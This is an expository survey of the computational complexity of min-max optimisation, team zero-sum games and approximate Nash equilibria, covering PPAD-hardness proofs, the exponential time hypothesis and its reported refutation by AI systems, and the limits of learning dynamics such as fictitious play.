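In a min-max problem, one player chooses x to minimize f(x, y) and an opponent chooses y to maximize it. Many machine-learning methods take this form, including generative adversarial networks, where one network produces imitations and another is trained to distinguish them from real data. At a first-order stationary point, neither player can improve its own outcome to first order by a small permitted change to its own variable. The natural counterpart of gradient descent is gradient descent-ascent, where x steps downhill and y steps uphill at the same time.

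Simultaneous gradient descent-ascent has no value that improves at every step, because one player's progress can undo the other's. Take f = (x − 1/2)(y − 1/2), a version of matching pennies whose only stationary point is x = y = 1/2. With a step size of 0.1, the players spiral away from this point, doubling their distance from it about every 139 steps until they hit the boundary. Linear programming solves the same game immediately, so this spiraling does not by itself show that a min-max problem is hard.

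The difficulty depends on the shape of f. A convex function curves upwards like a bowl, and a concave one curves downwards like a dome. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, supplied the last row of this table, where d is the number of variables per player and a query asks for the value or gradient of f at one point:

| Shape of f | Queries needed for error ε |
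|---|---|
| **Convex in x and concave in y** | polynomial in d and log(1/ε) |
| **Concave in y only** | polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| **Neither** | exponential in d, even when ε is inverse-polynomial in d |

Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis obtained the first hardness results in 2021, for problems where the permitted choices of x depend on y. They are closely related to variational inequalities. These attach a vector F(z) to each point z of a cube and ask for a point that satisfies the conditions for a stationary point, with F in place of the gradient. Because F need not be the gradient of any function, there may be nothing to descend, and the problem is PPAD-hard even when F is linear and the permitted error is constant. Now let

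f(x, y) = ⟨F(x), x − y⟩,

where the brackets mean that we multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results. If a rule keeps x and y close together, both players' conditions reduce to the variational inequality, so a stationary point of f solves it.

This argument depends on the rule. Bernasconi and colleagues point out that the 2021 lower bound on queries holds even for functions that are concave in y, which are tractable when neither player's options depend on the other's choice. Players' options are independent in this way in most applications, and for five years nobody knew whether that case was hard in general.

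### Hardness with independent choices

Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved that finding a stationary point is PPAD-hard when the two players' variables, x and y, range independently over a cube. Many earlier hardness proofs for Nash equilibria make one player imitate another, but in a min-max problem, rewarding one player for matching the other also rewards the other for avoiding a match.

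Their proof uses the distance between the players to represent a bit. They start from PureCircuit, the problem of assigning 0, 1 or ⊥ to the nodes of a circuit with loops. Each player holds a group of variables for every node, and the node has value 1 if the two groups are far apart and 0 if they are close together. Each gate takes the distances at its input nodes and produces a signal between 0 and 1, which multiplies a term of f for the output node.

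If the signal is 0, both players' incentives push their variables together, as intended. If it is 1, the term should push them apart, but by Brouwer's theorem, any term the proof can use also has a stationary point where x = y. Bernasconi and Castiglioni therefore choose the term ⟨F(x), x − y⟩, so that finding such a point means solving a variational inequality. Every stationary point of the whole function yields either a correct assignment for the circuit or a solution to the inequality. They derive both problems from the same End-of-Line input, so a solution to either gives the end of a path.

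A node's variables also affect the gates it feeds into, which creates an unwanted incentive of unknown strength. To counter this, the construction uses many copies of each node's variables and adds a different correction to each, with strengths spaced evenly over a range. In some copies, the correction nearly cancels the incentive, and these copies work as intended. In the others, the remaining incentive pushes x and y together, so these copies add little to the distance. The incentive grows only logarithmically with the number of copies, so the range of corrections can always cover it.

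Like other PPAD-hardness results, this one is conditional, but the lower bound on queries needs no unproved assumption. PureCircuit can't provide that bound directly, because an algorithm that sees the whole circuit has nothing to query. Bernasconi and colleagues therefore add a gate whose behaviour the algorithm can learn only through queries, and connect the problem to a classic lower bound for finding Brouwer fixed points. The bound applies even to algorithms with unlimited computing time between queries, so it covers every method that learns about f only by sampling its values and gradients, but not methods that can read a formula for f and exploit its structure.

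### Games between two teams

In a team zero-sum game, the members of each team share a payoff, and one team's gain is the other's loss. Teammates choose their strategies independently, so the game differs from a two-player game in which each team acts as one player.

Suppose two attackers each choose one of two gates, and a defender guards one gate. The attackers win only if they meet at the unguarded gate. If they could use a shared coin toss to pick the same gate, they would win half the time whatever the defender did. If they have to randomise separately, they can guarantee winning only a quarter of the time, because half the time they go to different gates.

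Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, completed the following classification:

| Teams | Finding a Nash equilibrium | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **One against one** | polynomial time | exact |
| **Two or more against one** | CLS-complete | exponentially small ε |
| **Two or more against two or more** | PPAD-complete | inverse-polynomial ε |

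A lone adversary's expected payoff is linear in its own strategy, so this case corresponds to the middle row of the min-max table. We can measure the team's progress by the most the adversary could make it lose, so the problem is tractable at inverse-polynomial accuracy. At exponentially small error, it is hard even for a team of two, although two teammates without an adversary could simply find the largest entry in their payoff table.

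When each team has two players, neither team's payoff is concave in its joint strategy, and the problem becomes as hard as finding an equilibrium of a general game.

### How the two-against-two proof works

In their proof, Anagnostides and colleagues rebuild Bernasconi and Castiglioni's function as a game. The original function contains squared distances, but a player's expected payoff can't contain the square of that player's own probability, so each team has two copies of its variables, x and x′ for one team and y and y′ for the other. The product (x − y)(x′ − y′) replaces (x − y)², and the two are equal when x = x′ and y = y′.

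A copying gadget makes x and x′ match. An opponent can bet on either x − x′ or x′ − x, and if the two differ, it earns the difference by betting the right way. The player who controls x therefore does better by moving to x′. Unlike imitation between opponents, this works in a zero-sum game because the copying player and the one it copies are on the same team.

Other players act as gates. Let V be the sum of these products at a node, and n the number of variables in the variational inequality. A node counts as 0 if V is at most 3n, as 1 if V is at least 3n + 1, and as ⊥ in between. A NOR gate is a player with three actions. Two of them give a high payoff if V at the corresponding input is above 3n + 1/2, and the third switches on the output. The player therefore chooses the third action only when both inputs are 0. A PURIFY gate again consists of two players with different thresholds, 3n +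 1/4 and 3n + 3/4.

The payoff now contains products of three probabilities that belong to three different members of the same team. To remove them, Anagnostides and colleagues first rewrite each product as a combination of cubes:

xyz = [(x + y + z)³ − (x + y)³ − (x + z)³ − (y + z)³ + x³ + y³ + z³] / 6.

They then replace each cube by straight lines. For any grid point p, the tangent to t³ at p is the line p³ + 3p²(t − p). Because the curve bends upwards, the tangent at a nearby grid point is higher than those further away. At t = 0.52, for example, the tangents at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 have heights of about 0.122, 0.140 and 0.130, and the true value of t³ is about 0.141. A new player chooses among the grid points and receives the height of the chosen tangent, so it picks the highest. (When the cube has a negative coefficient, the new player belongs to the other team.)

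The slope matters because it determines the other players' incentives. The tangent at 0.5 has a slope of 0.75, while the curve at 0.52 has a slope of 0.81, and a finer grid makes this difference as small as necessary. Since each tangent is linear in t, the new payoff multiplies at most two probabilities at a time, which makes the game a polymatrix game.

The last step uses the grouping method from the proof for general games to compress the many players into four, two per team. Each team needs two players because the payoff contains products of teammates' probabilities, and it can't contain products of a single player's own probabilities. With two players, each can supply one factor. Another copying gadget keeps the teammates consistent, and matching pennies between opponents again spreads their probability almost evenly.

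The proof uses n¹⁶ copies of each node's variables and requires ε to be below n⁻³⁹ in its cubic stage and even smaller afterwards. For n = 10, this means 10¹⁶ copies and an error below 10⁻³⁹. These bounds are enough to rule out a method that is polynomial in both the size of the game and 1/ε, but they imply little about an error of 0.01. Anagnostides and colleagues leave open whether the problem is hard for constant ε.

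*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) independently proves the same two-against-two result. Both papers also show that min-max problems are PPAD-hard when f is quadratic. This is the lowest degree at which the problem could be hard, since linear functions are easy. Bernasconi and colleagues prove hardness even when f contains no squares and each variable appears in at most three terms.

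### Symmetric rules and learning algorithms that fail

A year earlier, Anagnostides, Panageas, Sandholm and Yan had proved a related result about symmetric min-max problems, where swapping x and y only changes the sign of f. They showed that finding a stationary point with x = y is PPAD-complete, even for quadratic functions. We can see why from the function

f(x, y) = ½⟨F(x) + F(y), x − y⟩,

which changes sign when x and y change places. At a point where both players choose z, the derivatives are F(z) for x and −F(z) for y, so the point is stationary exactly when z solves the variational inequality. If F is linear, f is quadratic.

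This result limits learning when both players start with the same strategy and update simultaneously by the same deterministic rule, such as gradient descent-ascent. By symmetry, their strategies stay equal, so they can only converge to a stationary point with x = y. Unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm, no such rule with polynomial-time steps can always get close to one in polynomially many steps. The result left open whether players could do better by moving alternately or using different rules, which might lead them to an asymmetric stationary point. The 2026 hardness results rule this out under the same assumption, because they apply to finding any stationary point.

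Kalogiannis, Panageas and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis had already proved in 2023 that several natural learning algorithms, including gradient descent-ascent, fail to converge in some two-against-two team games. PPAD-hardness, which Anagnostides and colleagues suggest as the explanation, accounts for these failures only partly. A computer can solve any fixed small game by brute force, and an algorithm that fails on one may do so because of how that algorithm works, as gradient descent-ascent does in matching pennies. The hardness result also implies that replacing the algorithm can't solve the problem in general, because every polynomial-time method fails on some team games if PPAD contains hard problems.

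## How rough an approximation is still hard, and under which assumptions

The hardness results so far for two-player and team games concern errors that shrink as the game grows. If we fix an error such as 0.01 for games of every size, finding an approximate equilibrium of a two-player game becomes much easier, though probably not easy. A 2003 algorithm takes slightly more than polynomial time, and a 2016 theorem shows that no algorithm is much faster for small enough fixed errors, provided End-of-Line takes nearly exponential time.

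### Sampling from an equilibrium

The 2003 algorithm by Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta works because every equilibrium has a good approximation that uses few actions. Suppose each player has n actions and (x, y) is an equilibrium. We draw k actions at random from y, and let ŷ be the strategy that plays each action with the frequency at which it was drawn. If ten draws give two actions four times each and a third twice, then ŷ plays them with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. We construct x̂ from x in the same way.

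Against ŷ, each of the row player's actions earns the average of k independent numbers between 0 and 1. The expected value of this average is what the action earns against y. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the average is off by more than ε/2 is at most 2e^(−kε²/2). The two players have 2n actions between them, so the chance that any of their payoffs is off by more than ε/2 is at most

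4n · e^(−kε²/2).

This is less than 1 if k is greater than 2 ln(4n)/ε², so at least one pair of samples makes every payoff accurate to within ε/2.

Let v be the row player's payoff in the original equilibrium. Every action that x uses earns v against y, and no action earns more. Since x̂ uses only actions drawn from x, it earns at least v − ε/2 against ŷ, while no action earns more than v + ε/2. The row player can therefore gain at most ε by switching. The same holds for the column player, so x̂ and ŷ form an ε-approximate equilibrium.

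We can't sample from an equilibrium that we haven't found, but we can try every possible sample. There are at most nᵏ for each player, and checking a pair is fast. Because k grows like log n/ε², the algorithm takes time

n^(O(log n/ε²)).

This is quasi-polynomial time, in which the exponent grows only as fast as log n, instead of staying fixed as it does in polynomial time.

For ε = 0.1 and 1,000 actions per player, the sampling method needs 1,659 samples from each strategy, which is more than the number of actions. There are over 10¹⁵⁰⁰ pairs of samples to try. Support enumeration has only about 10⁶⁰² pairs of action sets to try, and it finds an exact equilibrium. Sampling has fewer pairs to try in larger games. With a million actions per player, it needs 3,041 samples from each strategy. It then tries at most about 10^36,492 pairs, compared with about 10^602,060 for support enumeration,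 though both are far too many to be practical.

The algorithm also slows down sharply as ε shrinks. If ε = 1/n, the exponent is about n² log n, which is consistent with the proof in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* that finding an approximate equilibrium with inverse-polynomial error is PPAD-hard.

### What polynomial time achieves

The known polynomial-time algorithms guarantee only large errors. A simple one by Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou guarantees ε = 1/2. It starts with any action i of the row player, finds the column player's best response j to i, then finds the row player's best response k to j. The column player always plays j, and the row player plays i and k half the time each. The row player loses nothing when it plays k and at most 1 when it plays i, so it could gain at most 1/2 on average by switching. The column player loses nothing against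 i and at most 1 against k, so it could also gain at most 1/2.

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 0 for a loss, the algorithm might start with the row player choosing rock. The column player then plays paper, and the row player mixes rock and scissors equally. The row player earns 1/2 but would earn 1 by always playing scissors. These strategies satisfy the guarantee but are very different from the equilibrium, in which both players choose uniformly at random.

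Later algorithms reduced the error to about 0.382, 0.364 and 0.339, and then, after a gap of fifteen years, to 1/3. The current record is about 0.30954, which Li and Li (2026), in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, achieved with the help of OpenAI's Codex. Codex proposed and refined candidate algorithms and developed the proof of the guarantee. (The exact guarantee is 0.30954 + δ, for any δ > 0, and the running time is polynomial in 1/δ.)

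Like its immediate predecessors, the new algorithm builds on a method by Tsaknakis and Spirakis. It treats the larger of the two players' possible gains as a function of their strategies and descends to a stationary point of that function. These gains may still be large there, so the algorithm mixes the strategies it found with others, including approximate best responses. Li and Li point out that the analyses of the two previous best algorithms were already tight, so improving on 1/3 required a different way of combining the strategies.

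An error of 0.31 is still very large. A player who earns 0.69 in such an "equilibrium" might be able to earn 1.

### Rubinstein's theorem

PPAD-completeness is the wrong tool for showing that small constant errors are hard in two-player games. If finding a 0.01-approximate equilibrium were PPAD-complete, the sampling algorithm would solve every problem in PPAD in quasi-polynomial time. Most researchers expect End-of-Line to take much longer. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein (2015), in *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?*, turned that expectation into a conjecture, now known as the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD:

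End-of-Line requires time 2^(Ω̃(n)).

The symbol Ω̃(n) means "at least n, up to constant factors and powers of log n". The conjecture therefore allows an algorithm that takes 2^(n/log n) or 2^(n/(log n)⁵) steps, but not one that takes 2^(n^0.9).

Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that if this hypothesis is true, then for some constant ε > 0, finding an ε-approximate equilibrium of a two-player game with n actions each takes time

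n^(log^(1−o(1)) n),

where o(1) stands for a quantity that tends to zero as n grows. The sampling algorithm is therefore close to the best possible for that ε, and no polynomial-time algorithm exists. The theorem doesn't give a useful value for ε, so between that unspecified constant and 0.30954, nobody knows what polynomial time can achieve.

Rubinstein's reduction turns an End-of-Line input of size n into a game with about N = 2^√n actions per player. Since log N = √n, we have

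N^(log N) = 2^((log N)²) = 2ⁿ.

If n is 10,000, the game has N ≈ 2¹⁰⁰ actions per player. An algorithm that solved such games in N³ steps would solve End-of-Line in about 2³⁰⁰ steps instead of 2^10,000.

As in earlier proofs, the game simulates a function f whose fixed points mark the ends of paths. Alice's and Bob's strategies each represent a point. Alice wants her point to be close to Bob's, and Bob wants his to be close to the image of Alice's point under f, so both are satisfied only at a fixed point.

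With a constant error, the players can get many small details wrong, so f must move points a long way. In earlier constructions, a path ran between neighbouring grid points, and the function might move a point noticeably in only a few of its many coordinates. Rubinstein represents each vertex by a codeword from an error-correcting code. Any two codewords differ in a constant fraction of their bits, so f substantially changes many coordinates everywhere except near the end of a path.

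The other difficulty is that each payoff depends on one action of Alice's and one of Bob's. With 2^√n actions, an action can specify only about √n bits, but checking a codeword and computing the next one could require all of the codeword's bits. Rubinstein solves this with a probabilistically checkable proof, in which a checker can detect errors by reading only a small random part. Alice's actions correspond to the parts the checker might read, so the players can compute most of f's coordinates from about √n bits at a time.

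Babichenko and colleagues had proposed a simpler reduction. It starts from a polymatrix game with n players on each of two sides. Each player has two actions and interacts with three players on the other side. The reduction divides each side into about √n blocks. In the two-player game, Alice names a block on one side and an action for each player in it, and Bob does the same for the other side. There are 3n interactions and about n pairs of blocks, so a random pair shares about three interactions, which is enough to test the players' choices.

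This approach works only if the polymatrix game is hard even when a small constant fraction of its players may play badly. Babichenko and colleagues conjectured that it is, and named the conjecture "PCP for PPAD", after probabilistically checkable proofs. OpenAI proved it in 2026, as Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*. So the simpler reduction now gives Rubinstein's conclusion from the same hypothesis, with a slightly stronger bound.

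### Constant errors with more players

When the number of players can grow, finding an equilibrium with even a constant error can be PPAD-hard. The sampling algorithm is no longer an obstacle to proving hardness, because it would have to guess a sample for every player, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of players. Rubinstein proved that for some constant ε, finding an ε-approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete in polymatrix games where each player has two actions and interacts with at most three others.

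For graphical games with two actions per player, Deligkas and colleagues used PureCircuit to find the exact threshold. The problem is PPAD-hard for every constant ε below 1/2, and it is trivial at 1/2 because every player can toss a fair coin. If a player's actions have payoffs a and b, the coin toss has an expected payoff of (a + b)/2, which is at most 1/2 less than the payoff of the better action.

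For a fixed number of players, the sampling approach takes quasi-polynomial time, but the error that polynomial-time algorithms can guarantee grows as players are added. The best guarantee for three players is about 1/2, and a general method for k players achieves 1 − 1/k. Deng and colleagues show that this growth is unavoidable under the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD. For every constant ε below 1, there is a number of players at which finding an ε-approximate equilibrium takes nearly as long as sampling. For ε = 0.99, that number must be more than 100, because the general method already achieves 0.99 with 100 players.

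The proof starts from a game G in which it is hard to find an equilibrium even to within a small constant error, and turns it into a contest. Each contestant submits a sequence of entries, one per round, and each entry lists an action for every player in G. In each round, a filter scores the entries by how well their actions do against the current mix of actions in all entries. It then removes a fixed share of the total weight from sequences with low scores. A contestant earns 1 if its sequence never loses weight, and 0 otherwise. After enough rounds very little weight is left, so the average payoff is close to 0.

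However, a contestant who knows the others' strategies can pick the highest-scoring entry in every round and almost certainly earn 1. This fails only if, in some round, nearly all the weight is already on entries that score close to the maximum. In that case, the mix of actions in that round is an approximate equilibrium of G. So if the contestants can't all gain nearly 1 by switching, we can extract an approximate equilibrium of G from their strategies.

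No comparable result exists for team zero-sum games. Anagnostides and colleagues call it an important open question whether Rubinstein's lower bound extends to team games with a constant number of players.

### The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis

The hypothesis for PPAD is named after a conjecture about 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which every clause contains three literals. In 1999, Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps on some formulas with n variables. Researchers have used this exponential time hypothesis (ETH) to derive lower bounds for many other problems.

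In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic independently proved that ETH is false. According to Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found its algorithm on 16 October without human input. OpenAI announced its own algorithm ten days later. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog *Computational Complexity*, Lance Fortnow gives its running time as

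2^(O(n log log n/√log n)),

multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the formula. It works for clauses of any fixed length and counts the satisfying assignments as well as finding out whether there are any. Both companies also published computer-checked proofs in the language Lean, with a slightly weaker bound in OpenAI's case.

The algorithm saves very little time. Ignoring the constant, it divides the exponent by √log n/log log n, which is about 3 for a formula with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ variables, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The refutation therefore matters for theorems that assume ETH but has no effect on practical computation.

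### What happens to the PPAD version

A faster algorithm for 3-SAT can also solve End-of-Line faster if End-of-Line can be translated into 3-SAT efficiently enough. The translation uses a variable for each bit of the unknown vertex and for each gate in a few copies of the circuits. Its clauses require every gate to compute correctly and the vertex to be an end of a path. The number of variables is roughly proportional to the number of gates, g, so OpenAI's algorithm solves End-of-Line in time 2^(O(g log log g/√log g)).

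Whether this contradicts the hypothesis depends on what n measures. In Babichenko and colleagues' version, n is the number of bits in a vertex, and each circuit may have Õ(n) gates, meaning n times any fixed power of log n. With n log n gates, the exponent is about n√log n · log log n, ignoring constants. This is more than n, so checking all 2ⁿ vertices would be faster.

In Rubinstein's version and in *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026), n is the size of the description of both circuits. The number of gates is then at most about n, so the new algorithm takes at most 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)) steps. This does not refute the hypothesis, which says that End-of-Line requires 2^(Ω̃(n)) steps. The tilde hides powers of log n, so the hypothesis allows for much larger savings in the exponent than √log n. The algorithm would refute the stronger hypothesis that End-of-Line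 requires 2^(cn) steps for some constant c.

The exponential time hypothesis for PPAD is therefore not refuted in either version. Deng and colleagues conclude the same about the original version, noting that it "already permits such factors".

Rubinstein's hardness result would still follow if End-of-Line could be solved somewhat faster than assumed. As Roughgarden states the theorem, an algorithm for approximate equilibria that was substantially faster than sampling would solve End-of-Line in time 2^(O(n^(1−δ))) for some constant δ > 0. For an input of size 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and δ = 0.1, that would mean dividing the exponent by 2¹⁰⁰ rather than by 3. According to *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026), the new satisfiability algorithms don't divide the exponent by a fixed power of n.

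Babichenko and colleagues observe that an even weaker assumption would give a superpolynomial lower bound. Their reduction needs only that the circuit problem it starts from takes time 2^(n^α), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, for some α > 1/2. With α = 0.75 and N = 2^√n, for example, 2^(n^0.75) equals N^(√log N).

Some results about equilibria did depend on the ordinary ETH. Braverman and colleagues used it to prove that finding an approximate equilibrium with nearly the highest possible total payoff takes quasi-polynomial time. Since ETH is false, their theorem no longer supports that conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. Fortnow makes the same point about the consequences of ETH in general.

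The conclusion may follow from a weaker assumption than ETH. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, and proves this equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any constant ε > 0. If a reduction turns a formula of size n into a game with about N = 2^√n actions, the hypothesis rules out solving the game in N^((log N)^0.8) = 2^(n^0.9) steps, and therefore in polynomial time.

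The refutation does weaken one argument for the PPAD version, its analogy with ETH, which is now a reason for caution. Babichenko and colleagues introduced the PPAD version "in direct analogy" with ETH, and Rubinstein supported it partly by pointing out how widely researchers used ETH.

### Evidence that PPAD and PLS contain hard problems

No one has found a polynomial-time algorithm for End-of-Line or any PLS-complete problem, but no one has proved that PPAD or PLS contains a problem without one. Such a proof for either class would also show that P ≠ NP, which was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow wrote *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). He believes P ≠ NP but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime.

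Part of the evidence comes from black-box lower bounds. Suppose an algorithm can access an End-of-Line graph only by querying a vertex and receiving the outputs of the two circuits. An opponent can construct the graph during the search. If the algorithm queries the last known vertex on the path from the source, the opponent extends the path to an unqueried vertex. If it queries a vertex off the path, the opponent makes that vertex isolated. This can continue until the algorithm has queried every vertex, so a deterministic algorithm may need 2ⁿ queries.

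The same strategy works for Iter, the PLS-complete problem in which a program maps each number to itself or to a larger one. When the algorithm queries the last number on the path, the opponent maps it to the next larger unqueried number, and it maps every number off the path to itself. Again, the algorithm may have to query all 2ⁿ numbers.

Rubinstein proved a similar bound for games with n players and two actions each. Finding an approximate equilibrium at some constant error takes 2^(Ω(n)) payoff queries, even for randomised algorithms and even if a small constant fraction of the players may play badly. Reading the entire payoff table takes n·2ⁿ queries, so no method that relies on payoff queries can improve on that by more than a constant factor in the exponent.

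These bounds don't apply to algorithms that analyse the circuits. An algorithm for 3-SAT that could only test assignments would also need 2ⁿ tests, but newer algorithms use the formula's clauses and take far fewer steps.

Cryptography provides evidence about these algorithms too. In 2015, Nir Bitansky, Omer Paneth and Alon Rosen constructed hard End-of-Line inputs from one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, which hides how a program works. Their program contains a secret key that determines a password for every number from 1 to 2ⁿ. Given a number i and its password, the program returns the password for i + 1. The correct number-password pairs form a path with 2ⁿ vertices, and a shortcut to the last password would reveal something the obfuscation is supposed to hide. The program only goes forwards, but the path can be made reversible by storing selected earlier positions,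 which is a standard technique.

In 2019, Arka Rai Choudhuri and colleagues built a path that uses proofs instead of passwords. Each vertex records a stage in a long count, such as the number of satisfying assignments of a formula, and a short proof that the count is correct so far. Such a proof is normally a conversation in which a verifier asks random questions. The Fiat–Shamir method removes the verifier by calculating each question from a hash, or scrambled summary, of the conversation so far. If nobody can forge these proofs, finding the end of the path is as hard as completing the count. The October 2026 algorithms also count satisfying assignments, but they take much more than polynomial time, so they don't undermine this argument.

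The amount of counting done so far measures progress along this path, so the construction gives hard problems in CLS, and therefore in both PPAD and PLS.

The security of the Fiat–Shamir method was itself an assumption. In 2021, Ruta Jawale and colleagues justified a suitable version of the method using learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving a system of linear equations whose right-hand sides contain small random errors. LWE is closely related to finding short vectors in lattices. They proved that PPAD contains hard problems if LWE takes at least 2^(n^c) steps for some constant c > 0. The proof uses the general form of LWE, so an attack that works only on the more structured lattices used in many practical encryption systems would not affect the result. A fast quantum algorithm for LWE would not refute it either, because P ≠ PPAD is a statement about ordinary computers.

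## What PPAD-hardness proves about learning dynamics

If PPAD contains hard problems, no learning rule can lead players to an approximate equilibrium quickly in every game, because a computer could then solve those problems quickly by running the rule for every player. This argument leaves open whether players would eventually reach one. Topological arguments answer that question for a few unusual games, and the answer for the rest is conjectured.

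### The simulation argument

A learning dynamic is a rule that turns the players' current strategies, or what they have observed so far, into their next strategies. Suppose that some dynamic has all of these properties:

- Each step takes polynomial time to compute.
- The players need only polynomially many steps.
- The rule works in every game.
- The strategies that the players end up with form an approximate Nash equilibrium.

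A computer could then find an approximate equilibrium of any game by picking starting strategies and applying the rule for every player. In a two-player game with n actions each, calculating every action's payoff against the opponent's current strategy takes about n² multiplications per player. If a rule did little else and always finished within n³ steps, the simulation would take about 2n⁵ multiplications, or 2 × 10¹⁰ for n = 100. Finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete at inverse-polynomial error, so such a rule would give every problem in PPAD a polynomial-time algorithm.

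If PPAD contains hard problems, every learning rule whose steps are quick to compute is slow to reach equilibrium in some games or never reaches it. There must be infinitely many of these games, since an algorithm that failed in only finitely many could store their equilibria in a table. The argument applies even if the players know one another's payoffs, because a computer simulating the players has all the payoffs anyway.

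The argument also applies to randomised learning rules, because a computer can simulate their random choices. If a rule succeeds in polynomial time with probability 1/2, the chance that twenty independent runs all fail is less than one in a million, and the computer can check each result. PPAD problems would then have fast randomised algorithms, which would be almost as surprising as fast deterministic ones.

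Milionis and colleagues point out that players who keep jumping to random strategies will eventually hit an approximate equilibrium, though it takes exponential time. For example, two players might each have ten actions, one that always pays 1 and nine that always pay 0. In a 0.01-approximate equilibrium, both must play the good action with probability at least 0.99. A uniformly random mixed strategy meets this condition with probability 0.01⁹ = 10⁻¹⁸, so the players would need about 10³⁶ jumps for both to meet it at once, even though the equilibrium is obvious.

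A rule that only has to work in some games may still be fast, as regret matching⁺ is in potential games. The argument also does not apply to games of a fixed size, such as those with three actions per player, because a computer can solve them by trying every set of actions.

Researchers often judge a learning rule by the players' average behaviour instead of their final strategies. If the players' individual averages together formed an approximate Nash equilibrium, the hardness argument would still hold, because the computer could calculate those averages. But the usual guarantee, which Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues describe as a folk result, is that the frequencies of joint play under no-regret learning converge to the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are easier to find than Nash equilibria, so PPAD-hardness does not rule out this guarantee.

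### Cheap steps and very long play

The argument also fails if play may last exponentially long, since the simulation would take just as long. The Lemke–Howson algorithm, for example, always reaches an equilibrium through easily computed steps, but sometimes needs exponentially many of them. Milionis and colleagues note that dynamical systems with easily computed steps can even converge to points that are PSPACE-hard to find. The difficulty of computing an equilibrium therefore doesn't prove, by itself, that players will never reach one.

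Slow convergence doesn't show that a game is hard to solve, either. Linear programming solves two-player zero-sum games quickly, but Daskalakis and Pan found that fictitious play can be slow on them. When the payoff matrix is the n × n identity, an unlucky way of breaking ties can make the error shrink only like t^(−1/n) after t rounds. With ten actions per player, reducing the error to a tenth would then take ten billion times as many rounds.

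Lemke–Howson is a poor model of learning because the players must jointly follow a prescribed path and remember which label is missing. A more natural dynamic would continuously adjust the players' strategies, from any starting point, in response to the payoffs at their current strategies. The best-known dynamics of this kind fail to reach equilibrium in some very small games.

### Shapley's game

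Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that fictitious play doesn't always converge to an equilibrium. According to Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, this overturned a widespread belief that learning was the natural justification for equilibrium play. *On the convergence of fictitious play algorithm in repeated games* (2024) gives a simple version of his game:

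| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **2** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **3** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

The row player wants to match the column player's number. The column player wants to be one ahead, with 1 coming after 3. In the only equilibrium, both choose uniformly at random and earn 1/3 on average.

Suppose both players start with action 1 and then follow fictitious play, keeping their current action if there is a tie. The column player moves to 2, the row player follows, the column player moves to 3, and so on around six cells. These are the numbers of consecutive rounds they spend in each cell:

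| Row, column | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First lap** | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 19 |
| **Second lap** | 29 | 44 | 66 | 98 | 145 | 214 |
| **Third lap** | 315 | 463 | 680 | 998 | 1,464 | 2,147 |

As in the slow potential games, the waits lengthen because old rounds still count toward the averages. Each lap takes about ten times as long as the one before, and the averages never settle. After three laps, the row player's action frequencies are about 0.13, 0.28 and 0.60. If both players adopted their averages as mixed strategies, the column player could gain 0.22 by switching, almost as much as the 0.23 it could have gained after two laps.

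The players do better on the cycle than at the equilibrium. In each round exactly one of them earns 1, and over three laps of the cycle the row player averages 0.40 and the column player 0.60.

Some starting points do lead to the equilibrium. *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample* (Ganzfried, 2022) tested 100,000 random pairs of initial strategies in a version of Shapley's game with payoffs of 0, 1 and 2. After 100,000 rounds, 33,403 of the runs were within 0.0001 of equilibrium. *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2022) attributes convergence in Shapley's game to a second cycle, through the three cells with the lowest joint payoff, where both players get 0 in the table above. If the players enter this cycle, their average strategies approach the equilibrium.

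The six-cell cycle doesn't depend on a coincidence in the payoffs. *Fictitious Play in 3x3 Games* (2007) describes Shapley's example as generic, with a stable limit cycle, and cites another game in which fictitious play is chaotic. The replicator dynamic, in which the probability of each action grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the player's average payoff, also goes round the same six cells, spending longer and longer in each.

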